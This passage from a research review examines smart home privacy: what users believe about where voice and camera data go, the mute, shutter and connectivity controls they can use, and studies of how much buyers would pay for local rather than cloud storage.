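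Both kinds of data would leave the home, so the home boundary can't explain why the answers differ. Contextual integrity can explain the difference, and also why a taxi request causes less concern than other transfers. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from five people whose interviews were built around the theory's own categories. Boundary theory better explains people's initial suspicion, which Zhang and colleagues found in every task category. They suggest using the two theories together, with boundaries for the major steps and contextual norms for the details.

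### What people think happens to their data

Most of the older adults thought of Amazon as a shop that delivers parcels, so their answers about it should be interpreted with some care. When the researchers mentioned an Amazon employee, the participants often pictured a warehouse worker rather than someone who develops Alexa. One woman was sure that Amazon's employees would know what she bought but said "they can't hear me in my house". None of the five was certain who could see their data.

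People who think their recordings already stay at home, or don't exist, have little reason to look for a device that stores them locally. *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory study by Al-Ameen and colleagues. About 30% of users in that study wrongly believed that their smart home devices didn't collect personal information, such as their name or date of birth. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Privacy Policies for Voice Assistant Applications* (2020) cites a study in which half of voice assistant owners didn't know that the manufacturer stored their recordings.

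Other people know that data leaves the home but have doubtful reasons for not minding. In *PowerCut and Obfuscator* (2018), some smart speaker users were comfortable because they thought that, with so many users, a company would learn nothing new from their recordings. In *User Perceptions of Smart Home IoT Privacy*, Zheng, Apthorpe and colleagues (2018) interviewed 11 American smart home owners, who generally trusted well-known brands to protect their privacy and didn't check whether they did. They also didn't realise that data from lights and thermostats could reveal when they were asleep or away, even though seven of the eight households included someone with a background in technology.

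Some false beliefs make the cloud seem worse than it is. In Al-Ameen and colleagues' study, 58% of users thought their devices' data would be stored forever, when it was discarded after a period of time. Confusion about the device can add to the suspicion. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) mentions users who weren't sure whether the mute button turned off the microphone or the speaker.

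Better information could strengthen or weaken the preference for local storage, depending on what a person believed before. Khatun and colleagues showed 35 people reports of the data their own devices were sending, and showed 132 others simulated reports. In both groups, people were more satisfied with a device if it behaved as they expected, and satisfied people were more likely to want to keep using it. Zhang and colleagues found that people who were more aware of a type of data collection tended to see more risk in it. One interviewee came to see energy data as private after realising that smart lights could reveal sleep patterns. But the correlation between awareness and perceived risk can't show whether learning about data collection generally makes people more worried.

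### Does "on-device" reassure people?

Kwesi and colleagues tested nine privacy controls for chatbots, including "local-only processing", which they described as a choice between running the AI on the device and running it in the cloud. It ranked last of the nine on people's willingness to use a chatbot. The odds of a higher willingness rating were a quarter of those for being able to delete a conversation, and the odds of a higher rating for how protected people felt were about a third.

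This doesn't show that local processing puts people off, because the statistical model compares it with deletion, one of the most popular controls, rather than with having no control. Participants were also told where the AI would run but not who could read the conversation, so they had to work out the benefit for themselves.

Each participant saw four of the nine controls, so about 157 people would have seen this one, and 33 were confused by it. One thought it meant continuing a conversation on another device, another that it was about speed, and a third that it controlled whether the AI could use knowledge from the cloud. Twenty-two people were concerned that a local AI would be less capable. Only 4% of those who saw the control had ever used it for emotional conversations, compared with 46% for deletion.

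Understanding the term doesn't guarantee trust. In *Impressively Scary*, West, Cagiltay and colleagues (2025) showed 21 Americans the AI models that Instagram and TikTok run on users' phones. TikTok's model estimated age and gender whenever the app's camera was open, even if the user wasn't recording. Instagram's model scored a selected photo for more than 500 concepts, whether or not the user posted it. The researchers told participants that they didn't know what the companies did with the results.

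Eleven participants discussed whether keeping the data on the phone would change their attitude. Six said it wouldn't and five said it would. The sceptics mostly distrusted the companies and assumed that an app that makes money from data would find a way to collect it. One wanted "definitive proof" of where the data went. Another said local processing made the analysis seem "a little less malicious", but still expected the app to use it for advertising on the phone. Some of those reassured were relying on the law to keep the companies honest.

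The demonstration also showed why local processing may not satisfy even people who believe the company. Several participants objected to TikTok analysing their faces without asking, wherever the analysis took place. A home camera that identifies who is in the room could provoke the same objection even if it sends nothing to the cloud.

Neither study was about home devices, but the findings suggest that "on-device" is a poor label for what people want to know. Kwesi and colleagues recommend replacing "local-only processing" with "Your conversations never leave your device". They haven't tested whether this works better. It would be clearer, but it wouldn't persuade people who distrust the company. The new wording is also a stronger promise, and Amazon, for example, couldn't use it for Local Voice Control because the Echo uploads the recording later.

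## What control do people have over each kind of sensing, and do they use it?

People can stop most home AI devices from listening or watching, but each control covers only part of what a device does. Someone who wants to remove old recordings and prevent new ones has to both delete the old ones and mute the device. Few figures exist on how often people use these controls at home. In interviews, owners often describe pressing a button or unplugging the device, but many don't know about the privacy settings or find them too confusing to use.

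| Control | What it stops | What keeps running | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microphone button on an Echo | Alexa hearing speech in the room | Control through the app, and voice commands through the app or a remote | Look for the red light |
| Camera shutter | The picture | The microphones | Look at the lens |
| Camera setting on a 2025 Echo Show | The camera | The microphones | Open the settings menu |
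| Presence Detection setting on a 2025 Echo Show | Sensing whether anyone is there | The microphones and camera | Open the settings menu |
| Deleting history | Storage of past activity | Recording and processing of new requests | Look in the account |
| Connectivity slider (a prototype) | Access from beyond the chosen range | The sensors, and recording to a memory card | Look at the slider |

### Muting the microphone

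Pressing the microphone button on an Echo disconnects the microphones and turns on a red light, according to Amazon's *Turn Your Echo Device’s Microphones On or Off*. Alexa then does not respond to speech in the room until someone presses the button again. People can still control the device through the Alexa app, and they can speak to Alexa through the app or a voice remote because neither uses the speaker's microphones.

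Google tells owners to mute the microphone with a switch on the back of the device, which often shows orange or red when the microphone is off. Muting stops the device from taking spoken requests and from checking short snippets of sound for "Hey Google" while on standby.

A mute can work in hardware, by disconnecting the microphone from the rest of the device, or in software, by making a program ignore the sound. Either way, the owner sees a coloured light or a switch and has to trust the maker about what the mute does.

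Some smart speaker owners unplug the device instead of using its mute button. *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* studied 16 people in Riyadh and Jeddah, who kept diaries, marked their speakers on maps of their homes, and then gave interviews. Several muted their speakers, including one who did so whenever she wasn't using hers. Others unplugged them for sensitive conversations. One woman explained, "I didn't trust the mute button". Another participant said that unplugging was his first solution and that he sometimes ignored the mute button. Several people also watched what they said near the speaker, which protects them only while they remember to do it.

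Unplugging a speaker requires no trust in the manufacturer, but it also turns off the speaker's other functions. One man in the study used his speaker to remind him to take his diabetes medication, which it could still do when muted but not when unplugged.

Candid Mic, a research prototype described in the study, could offer the same certainty as unplugging a device. It has no battery and gets its power from the user's deliberate action, so it can't listen unless somebody operates it, and nobody has to remember to mute it. The drawback is that users have to operate it, while people often buy a smart speaker so that they can talk to it with their hands full.

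The researchers also suggested a ring or necklace that would mute the speaker. Some participants liked the idea of muting without reaching for the device, but one thought the existing button was better. One man said he probably wouldn't wear one because he saw rings and necklaces as more suitable for women.

### Covering the camera and turning off presence sensing

A camera shutter visibly blocks the lens, so the user doesn't have to trust a light. Closing it also disables features that need the picture. Amazon's *Delete Your Visual ID on Echo Devices with a Screen* notes that Visual ID, which recognises people by their faces, doesn't work with the shutter closed. The shutter doesn't affect the microphones.

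A visible camera cover can change where people are willing to put a device. *PrivacyHub* (Windl, Thalhammer and colleagues, 2025) mentions an earlier study in which one participant became comfortable with a smart display in the bathroom after putting a shutter in front of its camera.

Amazon's 2025 Echo Show 8 and Echo Show 11 come with the camera switched on. According to Amazon's *Enable or Disable the Camera on Your Echo Show 8*, a single button turns off the camera and microphones together. Someone who wants to talk to Alexa without being on camera has to turn off camera access in the settings menu instead, and changing or checking that setting takes several steps.

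The same displays have a feature called Presence Detection, which senses whether anyone is there. It senses continuously, since it has to work when nobody is talking to the device. Amazon's *Turn Presence Detection Off or On with Your Echo Show 8* describes two ways to stop it. The microphone and camera button pauses it along with everything else, and a separate setting turns off only Presence Detection. People who assume the device senses nothing between requests have no reason to look for that setting.

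Some security cameras also have privacy zones. The owner uses an app to mark part of the view, such as a neighbour's garden, and the camera blacks it out. The neighbour may still be within range of the microphone, and she can't tell from her garden whether the zone exists.

### Transcripts and history

History settings take effect after the sensing has happened. Google lets Gemini for Home users delete a single item, the last hour, the last day, a period they choose or everything. A family can delete the hour in which the display picked up part of an argument, but only if they realise it happened, and deleting it does not stop the display from picking up another argument later.

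Turning off storage can also mean losing features. Since 28 March 2025, people who choose not to save their recordings have lost Alexa's personalisation features, according to The Conversation's *Everything you say to an Alexa speaker will be sent to Amazon* (2025). On the same day, Amazon withdrew local speech processing and moved people who had been using it to the setting that saves no recordings.

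Amazon said that less than 0.03% of its customers had used local processing, SecurityWeek reported. The option existed on only three Echo models, and only for customers in the United States with the device set to English, so the figure doesn't show how many people would use local processing if every Echo offered it. For example, if 1 customer in 100 could have turned it on, 0.03% of all customers would be 3% of those who had the choice, which would still be a small minority.

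Tabassum (2022), in *Understanding end-users’ privacy perceptions, concerns, behaviors, and needs in the smart home*, found that people wanted more control over their data but often didn't know which controls manufacturers already offered. In the Saudi study, about half of the participants said they checked their logs or adjusted settings. The others didn't know how or found it frustrating, and one complained that "there are too many choices".

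### Long lists and presets

In *Designing and Evaluating a Prototype for Data-related Privacy Controls*, Chhetri and Motti (2022) built an app called MyCam for an imaginary indoor camera. Users could choose which types of data the camera collected, whether it sent them to the cloud, whether the company could share or sell them, and who could receive them. They could also view and delete individual files.

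In an online survey, 105 American owners of smart home devices tried the app. When asked to turn off sending data to the cloud, 96% said they had. The app scored 62.5 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, below the benchmark of 68 for websites. In interviews, 10 other people said that so many options could easily overwhelm them. They were also unsure whether the company would honour their choices, which a better settings page can't resolve.

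The researchers then tried offering fewer choices. *Enhancing the design of data-related privacy controls for smart home devices* (Chhetri and Motti, 2023) reports a study in which 207 people used either the app with its list of controls or a version with three presets. People found the presets significantly more usable.

Presets are easy to use only if someone else has grouped the choices sensibly. In the presets that Chhetri and Motti proposed in 2022, "high privacy" turned off both collection and sharing, "medium privacy" allowed collection but no sharing, and "low privacy" allowed both. All three encrypted the communication. None of them lets a camera record while keeping the footage at home, even though the original list had a separate switch for the cloud. A security camera on "high privacy" would not record a burglary, and one on "medium privacy" could send all its footage to the manufacturer's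 servers. A preset for local storage would be easy to add, but a customer who sees only these three might not realise that local storage was possible.

### Controlling the connection

Instead of turning off a sensor, a user could limit how far its data can travel. Thalhammer, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *ConnectivityControl*, built a camera and a thermometer with a physical slider that has four positions:

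- **Offline:** the device has no connection. The camera can still save video to a memory card.
- **Access point:** the device creates its own Wi-Fi network, so someone nearby can connect a phone directly and watch live video.
- **Network:** people can reach the device from anywhere on the home network.
- **Online:** people can also reach it from outside the home over the internet.

A label lists the features and risks of each position on the slider. The slider is closer to a choice between local and cloud storage than a mute button is, because the camera can keep working while its data stay at home. This also means even the safest position does not protect people from being filmed. A guest who sees "offline" might reasonably think the camera is off.

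Thalhammer and colleagues showed that the devices worked, but they didn't test how people used them. Windl and colleagues tested how people used a related system, PrivacyHub, by installing it for a week in six households with 13 people. Each household had a large board showing its floor plan, with small dials for a door sensor, a smart plug and, in five homes, a light. Turning a dial switched the device between local mode, online mode and a shared mode in which another company's system, such as Alexa, could also control it. People could also switch modes in a web app. Lights on the board showed the data moving.

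Participants changed modes 244 times on the board and 203 times in the app, or about 11 times a day per household. Devices spent about 30% of the recorded time in local mode, 38% in online mode and 32% in shared mode. Some people switched modes whenever they left or came home, and two used shared mode only when they wanted voice control, but three said they had chosen a setting once and left it alone.

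These numbers probably overstate how often people would use such a system. The researchers asked participants to interact with it at least once a day, and a new board covered in lights probably gets more attention in its first week than later. The devices were less privacy-sensitive than a camera or microphone. People might keep a camera in local mode longer than a lamp, or they might put it online to check on the house from work.

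The study is more useful for showing what makes a control convenient. One participant who considered herself privacy-conscious admitted she hadn't changed the settings while she was out because she couldn't be bothered to log in to the website. At home, she found it quicker to turn the dial than to take out her phone. Another compared the dial to a circuit breaker because it made him feel the device was "really off". Of the 11 people who stated a preference, six preferred the dials and five the app, so a physical control doesn't suit everyone. Many participants also thought the board, about 20 inches square, was too big for everyday use.

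Several participants pointed out that they had to trust the system to do what it claimed. One still preferred it, because trusting one hub seemed less risky than trusting every device separately.

### Do a robot's settings affect what people tell it?

In two online experiments in 2020 and 2021, researchers described a companion robot called VIVA to 320 people, most of them students. VIVA was still in development, so none of the participants met it. According to the description, it could hold simple conversations, recognise emotions and move around the home by itself.

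In the first experiment, 128 people read about one of two versions. The strict version saved data locally and connected to the internet only on request. The lenient version was always online and automatically uploaded all its data to the cloud. The ratings are averages on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Strict settings | Lenient settings |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived privacy risk | 3.70 | 5.08 |
| Trust in the robot | 3.87 | 3.38 |
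| How intimate a conversation they would have | 3.71 | 2.58 |
| How long a conversation they would have | 3.37 | 2.78 |
| How likeable the robot seemed | 3.65 | 3.53 |
| Interest in meeting the robot | 3.49 | 3.25 |

The last two differences were not statistically significant. People didn't like the strict robot much more, but they said they would have more intimate conversations with it, which was the clearest effect on behaviour. This matters because a companion robot isn't much use to someone who is afraid to confide in it.

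The experiment compared two extremes that differed in both storage and internet connection, so it's unclear how much of the effect came from keeping the data at home. The robot survey by Mathur and colleagues separated storage from other features, but it measured what people would permit rather than what they would say to the robot.

In the second experiment, the researchers randomly divided 192 people into two groups. One group read about a robot with middling settings, and the other chose the settings themselves. Those who chose didn't trust the robot more, but they rated it as slightly more likeable (3.91 against 3.55), were keener to meet it (3.79 against 3.40) and would have a somewhat more intimate conversation with it (3.37 against 2.96).

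These effects are small, and the researchers used one-sided tests, which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. With the more common two-sided test, only the result for intimacy would remain significant at the 5% level, with a p-value of about 0.04. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that having a choice improves how people feel about a robot.

Of the 98 people who could choose, 24 had the robot save its data locally, 62 let it upload certain data and 12 let it upload everything. They knew that functions such as recognising people and receiving updates would depend on the settings. In the first experiment, participants rated 27 combinations of storage, connection and price, and they also favoured uploading certain data over saving it all locally or uploading everything.

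People also treated the internet connection and the upload of data as separate choices. Thirty-six of the 98 chose a permanent connection, so at least 24 wanted a robot that was always online but didn't upload everything, which a single "online" switch wouldn't allow.

The researchers suggest that a robot could be allowed to make its settings stricter automatically, for example when guests arrive, but never to loosen them without the user. The host would then not have to remember to change them. However, the robot would first have to sense the guests.

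### What a robot's remote operator sees

Mute buttons and shutters work badly for a teleoperated robot because the operator needs to see to do the job. The useful controls limit what the operator sees. For example, an owner could approve each remote session, keep the robot out of certain rooms, or have software blur faces and documents.

Researchers have found a trade-off between residents' privacy and how useful a teleoperated robot can be. How much a privacy filter hinders the operator depends on the task. An operator clearing the table needs to see the outlines of the plates but not the name on a letter beside them, while an operator sorting the post needs to read the name. A filter that makes a glass harder to see could also slow the operator down or lead to a breakage. A fixed level of blur will therefore hide too much for some tasks and too little for others.

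Keeping the robot out of the bedroom avoids this problem, but then the robot can't make the bed. People tend to be more sensitive about bedrooms and bathrooms than about kitchens and living rooms, so keeping the robot out of certain rooms would protect much of what they care about without affecting the operator's view elsewhere.

It also matters where the filtering happens. If the robot blurs the picture before sending it, neither the operator nor the company's servers receive the clear version. If the company's servers blur it instead, the company receives the clear version, though the operator could see the same blurred room in both cases.

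The people in the room also need to know when someone is watching. Windl's doctoral thesis on privacy proposes ways for household robots to signal states that affect privacy. A light that shows only that the camera is on isn't enough for a robot that can work alone or under remote control, because the camera may be on all day for navigation and many people would want to know when a person is using it.

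### Guests, partners and children

Anyone in the room can press a mute button, close a shutter or unplug a device. Most other controls belong to the account holder. A babysitter could mute the family's display, but she would need the parents to give her access or to delete what it has already saved about her.

A guest may not know that the device is there. Windl and colleagues cite a survey by Alshehri and colleagues in which 72% of bystanders felt uncomfortable about other people's devices collecting their data. Of the owners, 35% thought visitors had no right to privacy in their smart home, while 45% disagreed. A quarter thought it unnecessary to tell visitors about data collection. Many owners didn't tell visitors because they didn't fully understand the practices themselves. A host who tries to answer a guest's question about where the recordings go may therefore get it wrong.

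In the Saudi study, one man kept his speaker in his own room and said his family didn't know about it. Another remembered a female visitor who felt uncomfortable because a device with a camera was nearby. Some participants kept their speakers in bedrooms so guests couldn't use them, which also reduces the chance of recording the guests. One turned his off when someone came into his room, though he did this to protect his own privacy.

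A visible control can start a conversation. Visitors to some of the PrivacyHub households asked about the board, and in one home they changed the settings themselves. But they were playing with an unusual object that controlled a lamp, a plug and a door sensor. Turning off the security camera in a friend's living room would be more awkward. Windl and colleagues say that guests might avoid using such a control for fear of conflict, and that it could be more useful in a short-term rental, where the owner isn't there.

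People who live together may also want privacy from the person who set up the device. Windl and colleagues note that other household members often have no way to protect themselves from monitoring by the main user, and that in extreme cases people use smart home devices to spy on their partners. A mute button protects the person being monitored only if they can press it safely.

Parents and children can also disagree about what a device should record. Tabassum describes research on smart locks in which parents wanted a photo whenever their teenagers came home. The teenagers found this invasive and wanted their parents to receive only a text record, or nothing. A settings menu could offer both options, but the parents would usually choose. Younger children may have even less say. One father in the Saudi study put a speaker in his children's rooms to prepare them for the future, while another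 parent wondered whether children could have unlimited access to such a device and whether he could limit it.

Not every buyer wants controls for several people. Kqiku and Reinhardt surveyed 565 German speakers in *Toward Transparent IoT Purchases*, and many who lived alone saw no need for such controls. But people who live alone also have visitors, who don't help decide which features the owner buys.

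## Do people pay or give up convenience for local storage?

Many people say they would pay more for a device that protects their data, but they are less willing to if the protection makes the device less useful. In an experiment designed to make people answer honestly, buyers valued a device with no cloud storage less than one that stored data in the cloud without linking it to them. Few people have used the local options that companies have offered, though those options were a poor test of what people want.

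### What buyers say is important

Kqiku and Reinhardt asked 565 German-speaking participants to imagine buying a new smart device. Each person rated about half of 57 privacy and security properties from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("very important"). Participants rated basic security highest.

| Property | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Alerts when something needs the user's attention | 4.38 |
| Encrypted storage of passwords | 4.35 |
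| Encrypted communication | 4.35 |
| Processing only the data the device needs | 4.32 |
| Simple privacy controls | 4.29 |
| Naming the companies that receive data | 4.20 |
| Explaining why the device collects data | 4.10 |
| Open-source software | 3.29 |
| Using the device without an account | 3.22 |
| Help with informing guests | 2.76 |

In every group the researchers compared, more than 90% of people rated the same seven properties as important, none of which concerns where a device stores or processes data. Participants also gave high ratings to knowing where their data goes and choosing the cloud provider, but groups differed more on the provider.

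People who cared where their data was stored mostly wanted control and distrusted foreign jurisdictions. One wanted to "remain master of the house", and another didn't want data stored in countries such as the United States.

Three of the four properties about location were learning which company and country receive the data, learning whether it leaves the EU, and choosing the cloud provider. Only the fourth, a preference for processing data locally, was about the device itself, and it didn't mention storage. Valuing these properties isn't quite the same as wanting local storage, since someone who objects to American servers might be happy with a server in Frankfurt.

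Kqiku and Reinhardt distinguish between features buyers expect in every device and features that decide a purchase. Encryption and updates belong to the first group (one participant called this the "minimum standard"), so a label could show them as pass or fail. They put storage location, cloud provider and jurisdiction in the second group, and recommend displaying these prominently so that buyers can compare products. The distinction is sensible, but it rests on ratings and written comments. Participants never chose between devices or saw prices, so the study can't show that storage location decides what people buy.

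Privacy concern, measured with a standard questionnaire, predicted the ratings better than age, gender or interest in technology did. This isn't surprising, because people reported how much they care about privacy in both the questionnaire and the ratings. After correction for the number of tests, the only remaining age or gender difference was that people aged 70 and over cared less about encrypted passwords. A company therefore can't guess from a customer's age whether she will care where her recordings go.

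### What a privacy label does to purchase intentions

A privacy label summarises a device's data practices on the box or in an online shop, much as a nutrition label summarises what is in food. In *Which privacy and security attributes most impact consumers*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues (2021) showed each of 1,371 Americans three statements from such a label for a smart speaker or a smart light bulb. Participants saw the statements one at a time and said whether each made them more or less willing to buy the device.

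The researchers reported odds ratios, each relative to a label that says the device collects data to perform its function. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an odds ratio of 6 could mean that the chance rises from 20% to 60%.

| Statement on the label | Effect on willingness to buy | Odds ratio, cloud | Odds ratio, device |
|---|---|---|---|
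| No data stored there | More willing | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| No data retained there | More willing | 13.7 | 13.2 |
| Identifiable data stored there | Less willing | 5.4 | 6.7 |
| Data retained there indefinitely | Less willing | 8.5 | 6.3 |

Buyers liked having no data stored, whether on the device or in the cloud. A promise to store nothing on the device attracted them almost as much as "no cloud storage" (6.6), and identifiable data put them off about equally in both places. The gaps between the two columns are small enough to be chance, so the 6.6 is not evidence of a strong preference for local storage. This fits the experiments on glasses and phones, where participants also judged one arrangement at a time and showed little or no preference for the device.

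Telling people what one location stores can also raise doubts about the other. Of the 123 people who read that the device itself stored nothing, 17 wanted to know whether the data would go to the cloud instead.

The statements changed people's view of the risk more than their willingness to buy. "No cloud storage" multiplied the odds that people saw less risk by 22, and the odds that they were more willing to buy by 6.6. Several participants said they would decide based on price or features. The researchers expect all these effects to be weaker in a real shop, where buyers have much more information to consider.

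### How much would people pay?

In a choice experiment, also called a conjoint experiment, people choose repeatedly between products that differ in several ways at once, including price. Researchers work out from the choices how much each difference mattered, so nobody has to name a price for privacy.

In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) used this method with 1,999 American users of AI assistants such as ChatGPT. Each person chose six times between two subscription plans and could decline both. The plans varied at random in monthly price, whether humans reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained AI on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

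A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected the chance that someone would choose a plan. Raising the price by a dollar a month lowered the chance by about 1 percentage point, and a promise of no human review raised it by 11.6 points. Zou divides the effect of the promise by the effect of a dollar to value the promise at $11.20 a month. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46, and keeping conversations out of AI training $2.97. For highly sensitive tasks, the value of avoiding human review rose to $15.24.

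The plans in Zou's study didn't differ in where the company stored the data, so the study doesn't show how much people would pay for local storage. It does support the earlier finding that people care a lot about whether a human sees their data.

A weakness of such experiments is that nobody spends any money. People tend to name higher prices when a purchase is imaginary, which economists call hypothetical bias. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (2023), Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by making the purchase seem real. In the first part of the study, 130 Americans believed they would receive a discount coupon for a forthcoming $60 smart speaker or smoke detector. For each privacy or security feature, they made six choices between a $35 coupon for the version they liked less and a coupon for the version they preferred.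 The value of the coupon for the preferred version fell from $35 in the first choice to $10 in the last.

The researchers said they would pick one row at random and honour the person's choice, so anyone who exaggerated their concern for privacy risked getting a smaller coupon for something they didn't value. The row where a person switches shows the premium they would pay. Someone who accepts a $20 coupon for the better version, but not a $15 one, would pay between $15 and $20 extra. The device didn't exist, which the researchers explained afterwards, and they paid everyone $10.

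These are the smart speaker premiums, calculated from the published model for someone who defined both terms correctly and was filling in the first list.

| Change | Premium |
|---|---|
| From identifiable to de-identified cloud storage | $16.00 |
| From identifiable to no cloud storage | $9.10 |
| From de-identified to no cloud storage | −$4.85 |
| From sharing data with the manufacturer to sharing with no one | $9.68 |
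| From manual to automatic security updates | $8.44 |
| From no security updates to automatic ones | $14.95 |

Buyers would pay about $9, or 15% of the speaker's price, to avoid cloud storage if their data would otherwise be stored there under their names. If the company has already removed identifying details, the speaker is worth about $5 less to buyers without cloud storage. Each figure could be off by $5 or more, so the $5 difference could really be zero, but there is no sign that buyers would pay extra for local storage in that case.

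Participants thought no cloud storage was less risky than de-identified storage, but they valued it less, mainly because they wanted what the cloud could do. One described a device with de-identified storage as "much better and functional than one with no storage". This participant seems to have read "no cloud storage" as no storage at all, though a speaker or camera could keep data on a memory card or a home hub. The experiment therefore measured how much participants valued having the cloud, and they might have rated a good local substitute higher than simply having no cloud storage.

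Participants also had to take de-identification on trust, and Zhang and colleagues' interviewees doubted that companies would really do it.

In the second part of the study, 50 people compared whole labels for the same smart speaker. They would pay about $38 more for the speaker with the most protective label than for the one with the least protective. That is a lot for a $60 speaker, but they had just answered detailed questions about privacy and were giving up part of a discount, not spending their own money. Even the most protective label promised de-identified cloud storage, not local storage.

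People would also pay about $23 more for a speaker with no privacy information than for one whose label listed bad practices. Fifteen of the 50 said they would assume an unlabelled device was much like others on the market. A manufacturer with bad practices therefore has a reason to leave the label off. Emami-Naeini and colleagues recommend making labels compulsory.

In *About User Preferences and Willingness to Pay*, Mihale-Wilson, Zibuschka and Hinz (2017) ran a choice experiment on a highly secure and private digital assistant. People accepted that it should cost more, but they valued the protection at less than it would cost to provide. The researchers suggest covering the difference with advertising or different versions of the product, but not by making money from users' data.

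### What would people have to give up?

A device that works only locally may be harder to set up, update, back up and reach from outside the home, and its AI may be less capable. These drawbacks aren't inevitable, and studies have measured only a few of them.

Remote access is probably the most noticeable convenience people lose with local storage, but neither Zimmermann and colleagues' interviews nor the PrivacyHub trial measured how much people valued it. The PrivacyHub participants who switched modes when they left or returned home seem to have wanted remote access only part of the time.

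**Backup** to the cloud can preserve recordings when a burglar takes a camera and the memory card inside it. One participant in the coupon experiment mentioned saving information away from the device as an advantage, but the experiment didn't separate the value of backup from that of other cloud functions.

Participants would pay about $8 more for automatic security updates than for manual ones, nearly as much as they would pay to have no cloud storage instead of identifiable cloud storage. A local device whose owner had to install updates by hand could lose most of the extra amount people would pay for it, and one with no updates at all would probably be worth less to them than the cloud version. This comparison is rough because participants valued each feature separately and would pay less for several improvements together than the sum of the separate amounts. About a third of participants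 preferred manual updates because they wanted control or distrusted the companies.

**Setup** can take more work if the owner has to buy and look after a home hub. None of these studies measured what people would pay to avoid that work. The nearest evidence concerns multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Participants in the coupon experiment thought it was safer than a password alone but wouldn't pay more for it, mainly because it was more trouble.

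**Better AI**, which people may give up with local storage because local models do less, is harder to price. In the coupon experiment, many people said they would pay more for a device that used their data for personalisation, though the researchers had expected the opposite. Most of the people who chose settings for the VIVA companion robot let it upload at least some data, knowing that some of its functions depended on the settings.

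*A Multi-Region Investigation of the Perceptions and Use of Smart Home Devices* (Bombik, Wenzel and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research on smart televisions. Viewers said they would disconnect the television from the internet after reading about possible harm, but they were usually unwilling to protect themselves if doing so impaired the television's main functions.

### What people do when they have a choice

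The tiny share of Amazon customers who used local speech processing on an Echo is weak evidence of what people want, because few customers could turn the option on and it didn't keep all recordings at home. According to the blog post *Alexa Removing "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" Feature*, Alexa still sent audio to the cloud for calls, messages and announcements, and when a user taught it to recognise a voice. The post's author hadn't known the option existed, although their Echo Dot supported it.

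Amazon told customers it was ending the option because Alexa's new AI features rely on cloud processing, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported in March 2025. The company also said it would focus on the privacy tools its customers use most. That reasoning can become circular, because few people will use an option that few know about, and a company can then cite the low use when it removes the option.

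More people pay for privacy in AI assistants, but they are still a minority. In Zou's survey, more than 80% of users were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy protection.

Experiments with real consequences have given mixed results. Kqiku and Reinhardt cite a 2012 field experiment by Beresford and colleagues as evidence that people will pay little for privacy in some settings. Zou cites a 2017 study by Athey and colleagues, who found that small rewards and small amounts of effort influenced whether people protected their data more than their stated preferences did. By contrast, Emami-Naeini and colleagues describe an experiment in which Svirsky offered people a bonus for sharing their Facebook profile data. Many gave up significant amounts to keep the data private, provided the privacy benefit was clear when they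 chose.

Gopavaram et al. (2021), in *IoT Marketplace*, built an experimental shop for smart devices with privacy ratings and found that people would pay for better ratings. They also varied how the shop presented the choice, and this had a larger effect when people only selected products than when they bought them. Studies of hypothetical purchases may therefore exaggerate the effect of a label or a settings page.

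Counting what owners do also leaves out people who never bought a device, and the people most worried about privacy or security may be among them. Of the participants in the 2021 label study who had considered buying a smart speaker and decided against it, 26% mentioned privacy or security as a reason, 30% mentioned the price, and 44% said they didn't need one.

### The privacy paradox

Researchers use the term "privacy paradox" for the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. There are several explanations, with different implications for local storage.

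The simplest explanation is that people's preferences are weak. They can say privacy matters without spending the money or effort that protecting it may require. The coupon experiment partly supports this, since people recognised that giving up the cloud was safer but wouldn't pay to do so when the alternative was de-identified storage. However, they would pay about $9 to avoid identifiable cloud storage, so they do place some value on privacy.

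Another explanation is that shoppers can rarely find two speakers that differ only in where they store data. Someone who buys an Echo is also choosing its price, sound, voice assistant and compatibility with her lights, so the purchase doesn't show that she prefers cloud storage. None of the experiments above used the most direct test, which would be to offer for sale two home devices that differ only in whether they store data locally or in the cloud.

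People may also lack the information to act on their preferences. *IoTMarketplace*, a paper on a shop interface for smart devices, lists this among three common explanations, along with psychological biases and people's limited ability to weigh complicated choices. In the coupon experiment, 53% of participants' definitions of "identifiable cloud storage" were wrong, often because participants thought the term meant that only the account holder could access the data. The researchers corrected these mistakes before asking about money, but people buying a device in a shop wouldn't get that correction.

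Zou argues that knowledge matters more than concern in whether people use privacy tools. About 60% of users didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know used 0.34 more privacy tools, such as temporary chats, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with only 0.17 more. However, a two-point difference in concern would match the difference associated with knowing the policy, so the data doesn't show that concern is unimportant. People may also learn about the policy while changing their settings, so their knowledge could result from protecting themselves rather than cause it.

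Finally, some people may be resigned to losing privacy. They may care a great deal about it and still refuse to pay for protection they don't believe will work. Some of Kqiku and Reinhardt's participants rated privacy information low because they thought manufacturers "lie anyway" or because nobody could check it. In the 2021 label study, 82 of the 1,371 participants said that no privacy or security practice could remove the risk as long as the device collected data.

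If poor information is the main problem, clear labels should help local devices sell. Labels alone would do little for people who are resigned to data collection, who would also want proof that the data stays at home. If most people's preferences are weak, a local device will need to be about as cheap and convenient as its cloud rivals to sell, however well its maker explains the difference.

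## Are recordings safer at home than with a company?

Keeping recordings at home protects people from the company's staff, the company's plans for the data, and anyone who asks the company for a copy. It does little to stop an intruder who gets into the device over the internet. It also makes recordings easier to lose or steal, and easier for other people in the house to find. The protection works only if the recordings stay at home, and one well-known camera brand marketed its cameras with that promise but didn't keep it.

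Incidents involving cloud storage are better documented than incidents at home, because regulators and class-action lawyers investigate companies, and their cases produce complaints, court orders and settlement terms. If a husband reads his wife's conversations with a speaker, there is usually no public report. Many of the company cases ended in settlements, so in those no court decided whether the accusations were true.

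### Staff and contractors

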